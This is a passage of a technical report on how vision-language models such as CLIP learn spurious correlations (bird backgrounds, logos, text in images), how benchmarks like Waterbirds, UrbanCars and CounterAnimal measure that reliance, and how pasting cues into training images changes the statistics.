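# Reducing spurious correlations in vision-language models by data augmentation and retraining

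## What a spurious correlation is and how a vision-language model learns one

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that learns from images and text together. Contrastive VLMs turn an image and a text into vectors and score how well the two match. Generative VLMs take an image and a question and write an answer. Both kinds can learn a spurious correlation, which is a link in the training data between the right answer and something in the image that does not make the answer right. A model that relies on such a link does well on typical images and badly on unusual ones.

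Photographs of baby pacifiers very often include a baby. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) found that a version of CLIP, a contrastive VLM that OpenAI released in 2021, used the baby to identify the pacifier. The model made more mistakes when the picture had no baby, and when there was one, it could answer correctly by recognizing the baby rather than the pacifier.

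Researchers try to correct a model's reliance on spurious correlations by editing the training images, changing how much each example counts, or retraining some or all of the model. It is harder to determine whether a correction removes that reliance or only keeps the test in use from detecting it.

### Cues, shortcuts and groups

The core feature is whatever makes the label true, here the pacifier itself. The baby is a spurious cue. If the model learns to predict "pacifier" from the baby, that rule is a shortcut. A spurious correlation in the data does not always lead a model to learn a shortcut. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that a model could in theory train on correlated data and still use only the relevant features. In practice, models frequently use irrelevant features too.

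Waterbirds, a well-established benchmark, makes the problem easy to measure. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. Water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land.

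A group is all the examples that share one label $y$ and one value $a$ of the spurious cue, so Waterbirds has four. These are the training counts that *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) gives for them:

| Group | Training images | Share of the training set | Accuracy of a rule that looks only at the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
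| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

The background rule gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, which is 95.0%, without ever looking at a bird. (Answering "landbird" every time would score 76.8%.) Yet it gets every landbird on water and every waterbird on land wrong. Two different accuracies capture this. Write $\text{Acc}_g$ for a model's accuracy on group $g$ and $p_g$ for that group's share of the training data. Then

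$$\text{average accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,\text{Acc}_g, \qquad \text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g \text{Acc}_g .$$

The background rule scores 95% on average accuracy and 0% on worst-group accuracy. The average depends on how the test groups are weighted, which matters when comparing papers. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, so an unweighted average would give the rule only 50%. Sagawa and colleagues weight the test groups by their shares of the training set, which gives 95%.

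Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, picks the model parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ the model's prediction and $\ell$ a penalty for being wrong. The formula does not include the cue $a$. Every example counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry about 1.2% of the total weight, and a model that gets all of them wrong loses only about one point of average accuracy.

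Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier this way, a ResNet-50 with no language component. When they stopped after one pass through the data, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group, very close to what a classifier using only the background would score. After 300 passes, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. The network therefore seems to have learned to use the background first and learned most about the birds later. Some of that later learning was probably memorisation, because the fully trained network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still misclassified 40% of the worst group at test time. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* says large networks are prone to shortcuts partly because they can memorise the exceptions and keep the easy rule for everything else.

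Worst-group accuracy is a symptom, though. A group can also be hard because its pictures are dark or its objects small. Reliance is the more direct quantity: how much the answer changes when only the spurious cue changes. Measuring it takes counterfactual pairs, meaning two images $x_j$ and $x_j'$ that differ only in the cue, such as the same gull on a lake and in a forest. Over $m$ such pairs,

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_j) \neq f(x_j')\big],$$

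which is simply the share of pairs on which the answer flips. Where the model gives a score, the average change in score does the same job and picks up smaller effects.

### What counts as spurious

Not everything that helps a model without being essential is spurious. Many taxis are yellow. A model that misses taxis of other colours has put too much weight on yellow, but yellow is still a fair part of what a taxi looks like. Water behind a boat is different, because it isn't part of the boat. Yang and colleagues use exactly these two examples, and their way of detecting suspicious attributes can't tell them apart. They compute

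$$\delta(D,s) = \text{acc}(D \mid s=1) - \text{acc}(D \mid s=0),$$

the model's accuracy on images in dataset $D$ that contain attribute $s$ minus its accuracy on images that lack it. A large gap might turn up for yellow taxis and for boats on water alike. They leave the decision to a person who knows the domain, and it's hard to see what else they could do, since the difference lies in what the label is supposed to mean.

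Whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's shape would be the spurious one. A spurious correlation can also exist in the world as well as in the dataset. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls correlations like this world-induced. It calls a correlation sampling-induced if it comes from how the data was collected, as when only the waterbird photos carry a photographer's signature. More careful collection could remove the signature correlation, but a perfectly representative sample of bird photographs would still show waterbirds near water more often than landbirds.

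The surveys disagree on the definition. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require the spurious attribute to be non-predictive of the label and to appear under several labels. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* argues that a correlation can be perfect and still be spurious. This seems right, because if every waterbird in the training set sat on water, the water would still not be what makes them waterbirds. The problem would also be worse, since no training image would contradict the shortcut.

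Correction is more complicated for a VLM because it may need the background to answer other questions. A classifier with only two labels, landbird and waterbird, could discard the background, but a VLM's user may next ask whether there is a lake in the picture, and water is then the core feature. A good correction should therefore stop the water from affecting the answer to the bird question while leaving the water decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can still detect it from the model's internal vectors.

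### How a contrastive model learns and classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder is a network that turns its input into a vector, or embedding. A linear projection maps each encoder's output into a shared space, where it is scaled to length one, giving $u_i$ for image $i$ and $v_i$ for caption $i$. The dot product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is then the cosine similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$, which ranges from −1 to 1.

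Training goes in batches of $N$ pairs, and CLIP used $N = 32{,}768$. For each batch the program computes all $N \times N$ similarities, of which only the $N$ on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} \;+\; \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].$$

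The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$, out of all the images. The loss falls when the similarity of a true pair rises or that of a false pair drops. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The model learns $\tau$ during training, starting from 0.07, with $1/\tau$ capped at 100. Random guessing gives a loss of $\ln N$, about 10.4, and perfect matching brings it close to zero. Later contrastive models vary this method. SigLIP, for example, uses a loss that does not depend on batch size, as *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) explains.

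A model that can match captions can also classify, with no further training. This is zero-shot classification. The user writes one text per class, such as "A photo of a waterbird" and "A photo of a landbird", and the text encoder embeds them. The model compares the image with each text and returns the class with the highest similarity:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \; u(x)\cdot v(t_k).$$

Radford and colleagues point out that this is a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. With two classes, the decision depends on the sign of the score $u(x)\cdot(v_{\text{water}} - v_{\text{land}})$, where the subscripts stand for waterbirds and landbirds. If the difference between the two text vectors has any component along the direction in which image embeddings vary with scenery, changing the scenery changes the score.

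*SAGE* (2025) suggests that CLIP learns to associate the word for a bird with scenery because captions leave out the background. Someone who posts a photo of a landbird, for example, seldom mentions the land behind it. If most images paired with a text share an unmentioned background, CLIP may learn to link that background to the text as well as to the image. This explanation fits CLIP's training loss well. A caption about a gull has to score higher with its own photo than with 32,767 others. Most of those don't show the sea, so moving the caption's vector towards sea pictures helps, even though the word "sea" never appears.

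Generative VLMs often inherit these correlations from their image encoder. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) describes the usual construction as a frozen image encoder, most commonly CLIP's, whose embeddings feed a large language model. The encoder is frozen in the sense that its weights stay unchanged. The language model then uses the embeddings and the question to generate an answer one token at a time. The same paper found that CLIP was more accurate on images combining two concepts when those concepts had appeared together more often in its pretraining data. A similar pattern was clear in question-answering by generative models built on CLIP. This correlation across concept pairs suggests that the language model doesn't remove the encoder's biases, though it doesn't trace any one shortcut from encoder to answer.

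### Pretraining shortcuts and fine-tuning shortcuts

Pretraining is the long first round of training on general data. Fine-tuning is a shorter, later round on a smaller dataset for a particular job. A model can learn a shortcut in either round, and it isn't always obvious which.

Yang and colleagues attribute CLIP's association of pacifiers with babies to how often the two appear together in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. But they used a pretrained CLIP, which Radford and colleagues had trained on their own collection of image-text pairs from the web. Presumably those pairs contained the same pattern, which then became visible on ImageNet.

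Fine-tuning can also add a spurious correlation that a model did not learn in pretraining. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise blond hair on this dataset, its accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group. Yang and colleagues report that models with contrastive pretraining had not learned this link between gender and hair colour, so fine-tuning such a model on CelebA risks teaching it the link.

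A vision-language model can come to rely more on spurious cues without any change to its image encoder. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) sorted the images of each class by how strongly the usual spurious cues appear in them, then tested whether models did better on the images with weak cues than their accuracy on the images with strong cues would predict. CLIP's advantage on this measure fell significantly when a linear classifier trained on ImageNet was added on top of its frozen image encoder.

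A model can learn the spurious correlation in Waterbirds during both pretraining and fine-tuning. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP, before fine-tuning, did worse on waterbirds over land (70.1%) than over water (88.3%). Fine-tuning on a training set with a 95/5 split can then make the problem worse.

### Why an easy cue is enough

How much a cue can lower the contrastive loss depends on how many values it takes. Suppose the encoders register only one cue, which takes $k$ equally common values and always agrees between an image and its caption. Each image then matches $N/k$ captions equally well, so the lowest achievable loss is $\ln(N/k)$, which is $\ln k$ below the loss of $\ln N$ without the cue. A land or water background has $k=2$ and lowers the loss of 10.4 by about 0.7, so a model that used only this cue would still match captions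 very badly. A cue that is different for every pair has $k=N$ and can lower the loss to zero, which leaves almost no gradient for learning anything else.

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) added a spurious correlation to two captioning datasets, Flickr30k and MS-COCO. They gave each image its own number, overlaid it on the image in handwritten digits, and appended it to each of the image's five captions. The numbers were unrelated to the original content, all of which remained. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these data and also trained VSE++, a much smaller contrastive model, from scratch.

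When the test included the numbers, both models matched images and captions perfectly. The table shows the scores without the numbers. Each score is a recall sum, which adds the percentages of searches that rank the correct match first, in the top five and in the top ten. It covers searches from image to caption and from caption to image, so the maximum is 600.

| Model and dataset | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers, plus latent target decoding | With numbers, plus implicit feature modification |
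|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, MS-COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS-COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

VSE++ had learned almost nothing except the numbers. CLIP's result is more surprising, because CLIP could already match captions before the fine-tuning. It scored lower afterward because the training had suppressed features that it already had.

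The controls make it unlikely that the digits simply got in the way. CLIP's scores did not drop when the numbers appeared only on the images or only in the captions, which made them useless for matching, or when every pair had the same number. The more different numbers Bleeker and colleagues used, the more ordinary matching ability CLIP lost, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

The last two columns of the table show attempted remedies. Latent target decoding also requires the model to reconstruct the caption's meaning from its embedding. Implicit feature modification perturbs the features the model is using to tell pairs apart, so that it has to find others. Both helped CLIP, but only latent target decoding helped VSE++, and neither brought any model back to the score it had without the numbers.

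A unique number is about as strong a cue as anyone could build, and real backgrounds are far weaker, so these figures don't estimate how much a water background affects a bird classifier. Recall also measures only the features that affect the similarity score. CLIP's embeddings may still contain its old features, but with too little weight to decide a match. This is quite plausible because the embeddings have a fixed length, so more weight on the digits leaves less for everything else.

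The design follows experiments by Chen and colleagues in 2021 on image-only models with competing features, and in the same year Robinson and colleagues showed that training with a contrastive loss can lead to solutions that suppress some features, as *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) and Bleeker and colleagues both recount. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) later showed this happening during training. It put a different watermark in the corner of each image for SimCLR, an image-only method that learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. The loss dropped quickly to zero with the watermark and fell much more slowly without it.

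Something similar can happen without an artificial cue. Many chest X-rays show the same findings, so many reports fit a given X-ray equally well, but the model is still trained to match each X-ray to its own report. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) argues that once a model has learned what it can from the clinical content, it can lower the loss further only by using incidental details such as border markers, medical devices and the wording of the report. This was tested using heatmaps of where the model focused when the text described an enlarged heart. As the focus drifted from the heart to markers and devices, the share that landed in the right place fell from a peak of 0.394 to 0.213 at the end of training, even though the training loss kept falling.

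## Which shortcuts pretrained models have and how this is measured

The X-ray heatmaps are an example of attribution, one of three common ways to find out which cues a model uses. The other two are to compare the model's accuracy on images with and without a cue, and to compare its answers to two images that differ only in the cue. These methods sometimes give different results, even on the same images, so the reliability of a claim that a pretrained model has a certain shortcut depends on how the shortcut was measured.

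### Three measures of reliance

An accuracy gap, like the one Yang and colleagues computed for pacifiers, is the easiest measure to obtain because it requires no picture editing. However, the pictures with and without the cue may differ in other ways. Pacifiers without a baby might also be smaller in the frame or lie at odd angles, and the gap would include the effect of those differences.

Some benchmarks have no comparison set. *MM-SPUBENCH* (2024) consists of 2,400 multiple-choice questions for generative VLMs and covers nine kinds of cue, including background, lighting and viewing angle. It uses images whose true class was not among CLIP's first few guesses. GPT-4V, a generative VLM from OpenAI, then identified the misleading cues in these images. In one image, a boot stands by a bathroom sink, and a model identifies it as a container for liquids. The mouthwash bottle next to the boot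 may well have caused the error, but confirming this would require a picture of the same boot without the mouthwash.

Counterfactual pairs, which are images that differ only in the shortcut feature, can be used to measure how much a model relies on that feature. Waterbirds comes close to a set of such pairs, since Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds onto their backgrounds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water, a loss of 8.6 points. For waterbirds, accuracy was 18.2 points lower on land than on water. Even these gaps may understate reliance, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If every bird appeared on both backgrounds, and changing the background turned a share $a$ of all answers from right to wrong and a share $b$ from wrong to right, the accuracy gap would be $a-b$,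 but the share of answers that flipped would be $a+b$.

The weakness of image pairs is that editing can introduce unintended changes. A pasted bird can have hard edges or the wrong light, and a generative editor that replaces the background may also alter the animal.

Attribution looks for the parts of an image, or of the model, that raised the score. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, introduced a method of this kind for CLIP, whose image encoder divides a picture into small square patches. Their method groups patches with similar embeddings into clusters, prevents the encoder from using one cluster at a time, and records how far the similarity between image and text falls:

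$$\Delta_k = u\cdot v - u_{(k)}\cdot v .$$

Here $u$ is the image embedding, $u_{(k)}$ is the same embedding with cluster $k$ blocked, and $v$ is the text embedding. A cluster with a large $\Delta_k$ mattered a lot. To check the heatmaps, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise, step by step, and measured how quickly CLIP's accuracy fell. It fell faster than with any of the older methods they tried.

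A heatmap can be faithful in this sense and still mislead, because it explains one label's score, while the decision depends on the difference between two labels' scores. For example, the bird in a picture may fit "duck" and "goose" almost equally well, while the water adds slightly more to the score for "duck". The heatmap for "duck" will then lie mostly on the bird, even though the water determined the answer.

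### Model size and training data

The broadest survey of pretrained models, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026), tested 194 contrastive VLMs, nearly every one in the public OpenCLIP repository. The models come from 16 families and have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. Their 24 training datasets each contain 13 million to 12.8 billion samples.

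Each model classified images zero-shot from ImageNet, CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, the models classified hair colour, and gender was the spurious cue. Each UrbanCars image shows a city or country car pasted onto a city or country scene, beside a second object that also suggests one or the other. The correlations below are Spearman's, which compare two rankings of the models and range from −1 to 1.

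| | ImageNet, accuracy | CelebA, worst-group accuracy | UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with training-data size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean effect of a larger model, all else equal | +2.63 points | −0.56 points | −4.22 points |
| Comparisons in which the larger model did better / worse | 25 / 1 | 10 / 16 | 12 / 13 |

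The lower half of the table comes from 11 sets of models that differ only in size, so the comparison isn't affected by large models' tendency to be newer and to have more training data. Larger models were almost always better on ImageNet, but on UrbanCars they were better only about half the time.

The average of −4.22 points is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes every possible pair within each set, so one odd model can count several times. The results also vary widely. In one set of four models, worst-group accuracy goes from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grow. The nine comparisons among SigLIP and SigLIP2 models average a loss of about 15 points, while the other 17 average a gain of about 1.5. It is fair to conclude that a larger model offers no dependable protection against the two cues in UrbanCars, but it is much less certain that size itself does harm.

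Worst-group accuracy was more consistently related to training-data size than to model size. The difference was clearest for cars whose background and second object both contradicted the label, where accuracy correlated at 0.54 with data size and only 0.16 with model size. When both cues agreed with the label, the correlations were 0.53 and 0.52. Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models mainly get better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context agrees with the label.

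They also attribute gains of up to 25 points to careful filtering of the training data. That figure is the difference between the average for models trained on a filtered dataset, DFNDR-2B (78.7%), and the average for models trained on an unfiltered one of similar size, CommonCrawl-2.5B (54.1%), but the two averages cover different kinds of model. In the same results, however, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B, which comes from the same source, both average 62.0% on UrbanCars, although the filtered data gave far better accuracy on ImageNet.

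Worst-group accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompts. If the prompts favour "country car" for every image, accuracy on city cars will be low on any background. When Sarridis and colleagues replaced their prompts with 80 standard templates, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The best of their 194 models reached 86.4% on UrbanCars. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 87.2% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, one of the oldest models in the repository. The two teams presumably described the classes differently, so rankings of models on this benchmark deserve some caution. The general decline from ImageNet to CelebA to UrbanCars remained after the change of prompts.

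### The dispute over CounterAnimal

Images with pasted cars and birds are artificial, so in 2024 Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, CounterAnimal, from real photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as pictures of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, an app where people share wildlife photographs. One part shows the animals in their usual surroundings, and the other shows them in unusual ones, such as a polar bear on grass. CLIP models are less accurate on the second part, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models rely on the background.

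Rubinstein and colleagues removed the background from photographs to test whether it caused the whole gap. They used a segmentation model to divide each photograph into regions. For each region, they painted everything else grey and enlarged the region to fill the frame. They then classified the region that best matched the true label. For CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap fell from 15.0 points to 8.5, which suggests that the background did not cause all of it.

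The gap was almost the same, 8.8 points, when the region was chosen without the true label, by taking the one on which several models were, on average, most certain of their answers. A more serious concern than the use of the true label is that cropping makes small animals large, so some of the 6.5-point reduction may have come from size rather than background.

Rubinstein and colleagues also report that the gap narrowed only slightly for AlphaCLIP, from 17.0 to 15.2 points. This result is less convincing because AlphaCLIP takes a mask as an extra image channel, which directs it to the animal but leaves the background in the picture.

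The same cut-outs made far more difference on pasted images, raising CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0% on Waterbirds and from 87.2% to 100% on UrbanCars. When the true label was not used to choose the region, the Waterbirds figure was only 86.8%. These results show that CLIP does rely on backgrounds, but it is unclear how much of that reliance CounterAnimal measures.

Agarwal and colleagues used attribution heatmaps to test how often the background causes CLIP's mistakes on CounterAnimal. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the images in the easier half of the dataset and 46.6% in the harder half. For each mistake, they drew a heatmap for CLIP's wrong label and checked whether it lay on the animal or on its surroundings. They attributed 6.23% of the mistakes in the easier half and 7.26% in the harder half to the background. These mistakes make up about 2.0% and 3.4% of all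 images in the two halves, so they account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Confusion between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up 60.4% of the mistakes. Pose may matter as well, since the flamingos in the two halves stand differently.

They add that CLIP's own accuracy determined which images counted as easy or hard. If so, this selection method created some of the gap, at least for CLIP.

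To separate these factors, Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR from 50 images in each of 33 ImageNet classes. They used an image-editing model to put the object from each image into 20 backgrounds, which gave 33,000 images. They then changed each of those in 11 ways, including four changes of size and two of viewpoint. New backgrounds alone lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.78 points on average. The drop was close to zero for a few classes and more than 50 points for others.

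Changing the object's size and viewpoint lowered scores further. One ViT-L/14 model, trained on DataComp-1B, scored 62.2% with new backgrounds, 32.6% when the object also shrank and 30.3% when the viewpoint also changed. The causes seem to differ. Shrinking the object nearly doubled the share of mistakes attributed to the background using heatmaps, from 15.7% to 30.2%, presumably because there was less of the object to see. A new viewpoint barely changed that share.

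Two measures also disagree about the same images in COVAR. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8% of the pictures with new backgrounds, and the editing added about half of those mistakes, but the heatmaps attributed only 15.6% of the mistakes to the background. The editing model may have damaged some of the objects. The heatmaps may also miss cases where the background changes a close decision between two similar animals, and they would miss such cases in CounterAnimal too. The background therefore probably accounts for more than 1.4 points of the CounterAnimal gap, but it's hard to defend attributing all 14.5 points to it.

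COVAR's results on model design broadly match those of the survey of 194 models. The background caused 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8% of the COVAR mistakes made by three models of increasing size trained on the same LAION-2B data. Smaller patches seem to help. In matched comparisons by Sarridis and colleagues, increasing the patch size from 16 to 32 pixels lowered worst-group accuracy by 6.8 points on UrbanCars but made little difference on CelebA.

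All this matters for any method whose makers claim that it removed background reliance because it narrowed the CounterAnimal gap. Let $G$ be the gap on the full photographs and $G_{\text{cut}}$ the gap on the cut-out animals. A rough estimate of the background's part is

$$G_{\text{background}} \approx G - G_{\text{cut}},$$

which is 6.5 points for CLIP ViT-L/14. A method that did nothing except remove background reliance could close about 6.5 of the 15 points. If it closes ten, it must have improved something else too, such as the recognition of small or oddly posed animals. If it closes five, it may not have touched the background at all. Measuring both gaps before and after retraining would help to tell these cases apart, and so would the two accuracies behind each gap, because a model that simply gets worse on ordinary photographs will also show a smaller gap.

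### Text, logos and faces

Measuring an accuracy gap or building a counterfactual pair requires choosing a cue to test in advance. Attribution can reveal cues that nobody had thought to test. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) uses it to explain why a model places two images close together. The method starts from the dot product of the two embeddings and works backwards through the network, layer by layer, to divide the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each image.

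CLIP's similarity score for two photographs of garbage trucks came partly from a logo in the lower left corner, and its score for photographs of fish came from the faces of people in the picture. Two image-only models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, matched the garbage trucks by the trucks themselves but also matched the fish photographs by the people. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training method matters as well as the data. This makes sense for CLIP, since words and faces in a picture often help to identify its caption.

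They also tested the heatmap results by intervening on the model. A linear classifier on CLIP's embeddings distinguished eight kinds of truck and van with 85.0% accuracy. Adding a logo to every image reduced this to 80.5%, while a conventionally trained network of the same design lost only 0.6 points. When they removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most strongly to text, accuracy on the images with logos returned to 85.0%, so what the heatmaps showed had evidently affected the answers.

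PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, had a similar weakness. It matched chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients partly by the writing on the images. A classifier on its embeddings reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the 25 negative test X-rays from one source and in none of the 45 from the other. The 40% rate is imprecise because the sample is so small, but the average accuracy does not show the difference between the sources.

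Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, searched inside the model instead of comparing pairs of images. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as the sum of a few active components out of a large stock, here 64 out of 30,000. Many components respond to something a person can recognise, such as clip art. They estimated the contribution of component $j$ to the similarity $y$ between an image and a text as

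$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

where $a_j$ is how active the component is. This approximates how far the score would fall if the component were zero. For each ImageNet class they worked out how much each component normally contributes. They then looked for images that did not belong to the class but scored highly for it, and flagged any component whose contribution was unusually large, commonly more than three standard deviations above normal. People inspected the flagged components by hand.

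The search found more than 220 failure cases of four kinds:

- A class name has two meanings, such as "crane" for a bird and a machine.
- A compound name such as "Egyptian cat" misleads the model.
- Writing in the picture raises the score.
- A spurious visual cue raises the score.

The first two are problems with the text prompt more than shortcuts as this report uses the term. They matter here because an accuracy test can't distinguish errors caused by a confusing name from errors caused by a misleading background.

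Text prompts were also more robust to spurious visual cues than linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image embeddings. This fits *Spuriosity Rankings*, which found that adding such a classifier reduced CLIP's advantage. Prompts did much worse with ambiguous names and with writing in the picture. Larger CLIP models consistently did better, unlike on UrbanCars, but Dreyer and colleagues tested only a few sizes.

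Their study of skin cancer shows that a component with a small attribution score can still have a large effect. They trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the embeddings of WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for skin images. Two components for red or pink backgrounds contributed only 4.9% and 2.8% to the classifier's output on average. But when they added red to the images, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. The classifier had learned to associate redness with lesions other than melanoma. Retraining it with random variation along the red component reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from 20.6 points to 5.1.

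### What happens in generative models

A generative VLM can fail in two ways when an object and a cue usually appear together. It may overlook the object when the cue is missing, or report the object when only the cue is there. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, measured both. For an object such as a fire hydrant and a cue such as a road, they asked the model whether it saw the object and computed

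$$\text{recognition gap} = P(\text{yes}\mid \text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes}\mid \text{object, no cue}),$$

$$\text{hallucination gap} = P(\text{yes}\mid \text{no object, cue}) - P(\text{yes}\mid \text{no object, no cue}).$$

SpurLens finds the cues automatically. GPT-4 proposes 32 things that often appear with an object and filters out unsuitable ones, such as parts of the object itself. An object detector then scores every image for each remaining cue. The model under test answers three differently worded yes-or-no questions about the images with the highest and lowest scores, and SpurLens keeps the cue with the largest gap between the two groups. Human annotators agreed with the detector on 93% of the COCO images they checked and 90% of the ImageNet images.

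GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, when the cues were present and 67.6% when they were removed. Its rate of reporting objects that were not in the image was 26 times higher with the cues. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It was seven times as likely to report a hydrant that was not there in a street scene as in a random picture.

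The recognition gap has the same weakness as the CounterAnimal gap, since a hydrant in a warehouse may be harder to see for reasons unrelated to the missing street. The hallucination gap is better evidence because there is no object whose size or pose could differ, so something else in the picture must prompt the "yes". But street scenes are more likely than kitchens to contain a small hydrant that the dataset's annotators missed, and a ratio such as 26 can reflect a small absolute increase when the starting rate is very low.

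Keeping the largest of many gaps also pushes the estimates upward. Hosseini and colleagues compared their results with a random baseline and found the effects too large to be due to chance, but they warn against using the figures to rank models. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 7 to 11 billion parameters, so the gaps may differ in size in larger or newer systems.

Asking the model to reason first, combining several prompts, or even telling it which cues were spurious did not significantly reduce the bias. Hosseini and colleagues also deleted the image tokens covering the object (the encoder output that the language model receives for that area), and the models still often reported seeing it. The image encoder showed similar biases when tested alone, so the shortcut seems to begin at least partly in the encoder, which the prompt does not affect.

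## Editing the training images: pasting, swapping, masking and generating

If a shortcut begins in the image encoder, correcting it means changing what the encoder learns, and one way to do that is to edit the training images. An edit can add the spurious cue to images that lack it, remove it from images that have it, or exchange one cue for another. The aim is to make the cue equally likely under every label. With $y$ for the label and $a$ for the value of the cue,

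$$P(a \mid y) = P(a) \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and every } y.$$

When this holds, the cue alone does not help predict the label, but it can still help in combination with something else, such as traces of the editing. Most of the evidence on editing comes from image classifiers with no language component.

### The arithmetic of pasting

Suppose a training set has the same number of class A and class B images, and the cue appears in 90% of the A images and 10% of the B images. A model that predicts A when the cue is present and B otherwise classifies 90% of these images correctly.

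Pasting unrelated objects onto these images leaves both figures unchanged, so the model has as much reason as before to use the cue.

Pasting the cue itself onto a random half of all images does change them. Half of the images that lacked the cue now have it, so its share rises to 95% in A and 55% in B. Seeing the cue now favours A by only 1.7 to one. However, 5% of the A images and 45% of the B images still lack the cue, so its absence favours B by nine to one, exactly as before. Pasting onto more images doesn't change that ratio. If $q_y$ is the original share of images in class $y$ with the cue, and $p$ is the share of images that receive a paste, then

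$$P(\text{no cue} \mid y) = (1-p)(1-q_y),$$

and $p$ cancels when one class is divided by the other. More pasting only makes images without the cue rarer. At $p=1$ there are none left and the cue tells the model nothing, but then the model has never seen an image without the cue, and its training doesn't determine how it will treat one.

Pasting the cue onto eight ninths of the B images that lack it raises the share of B images with the cue from 10% to 90%, matching A. But any marks that pasting leaves, such as hard edges, then occur in 80% of B images and no A images. A model that predicts B when a mark is present and A otherwise is right on all A images and 80% of B images, or 90% overall, the same accuracy as the original shortcut.

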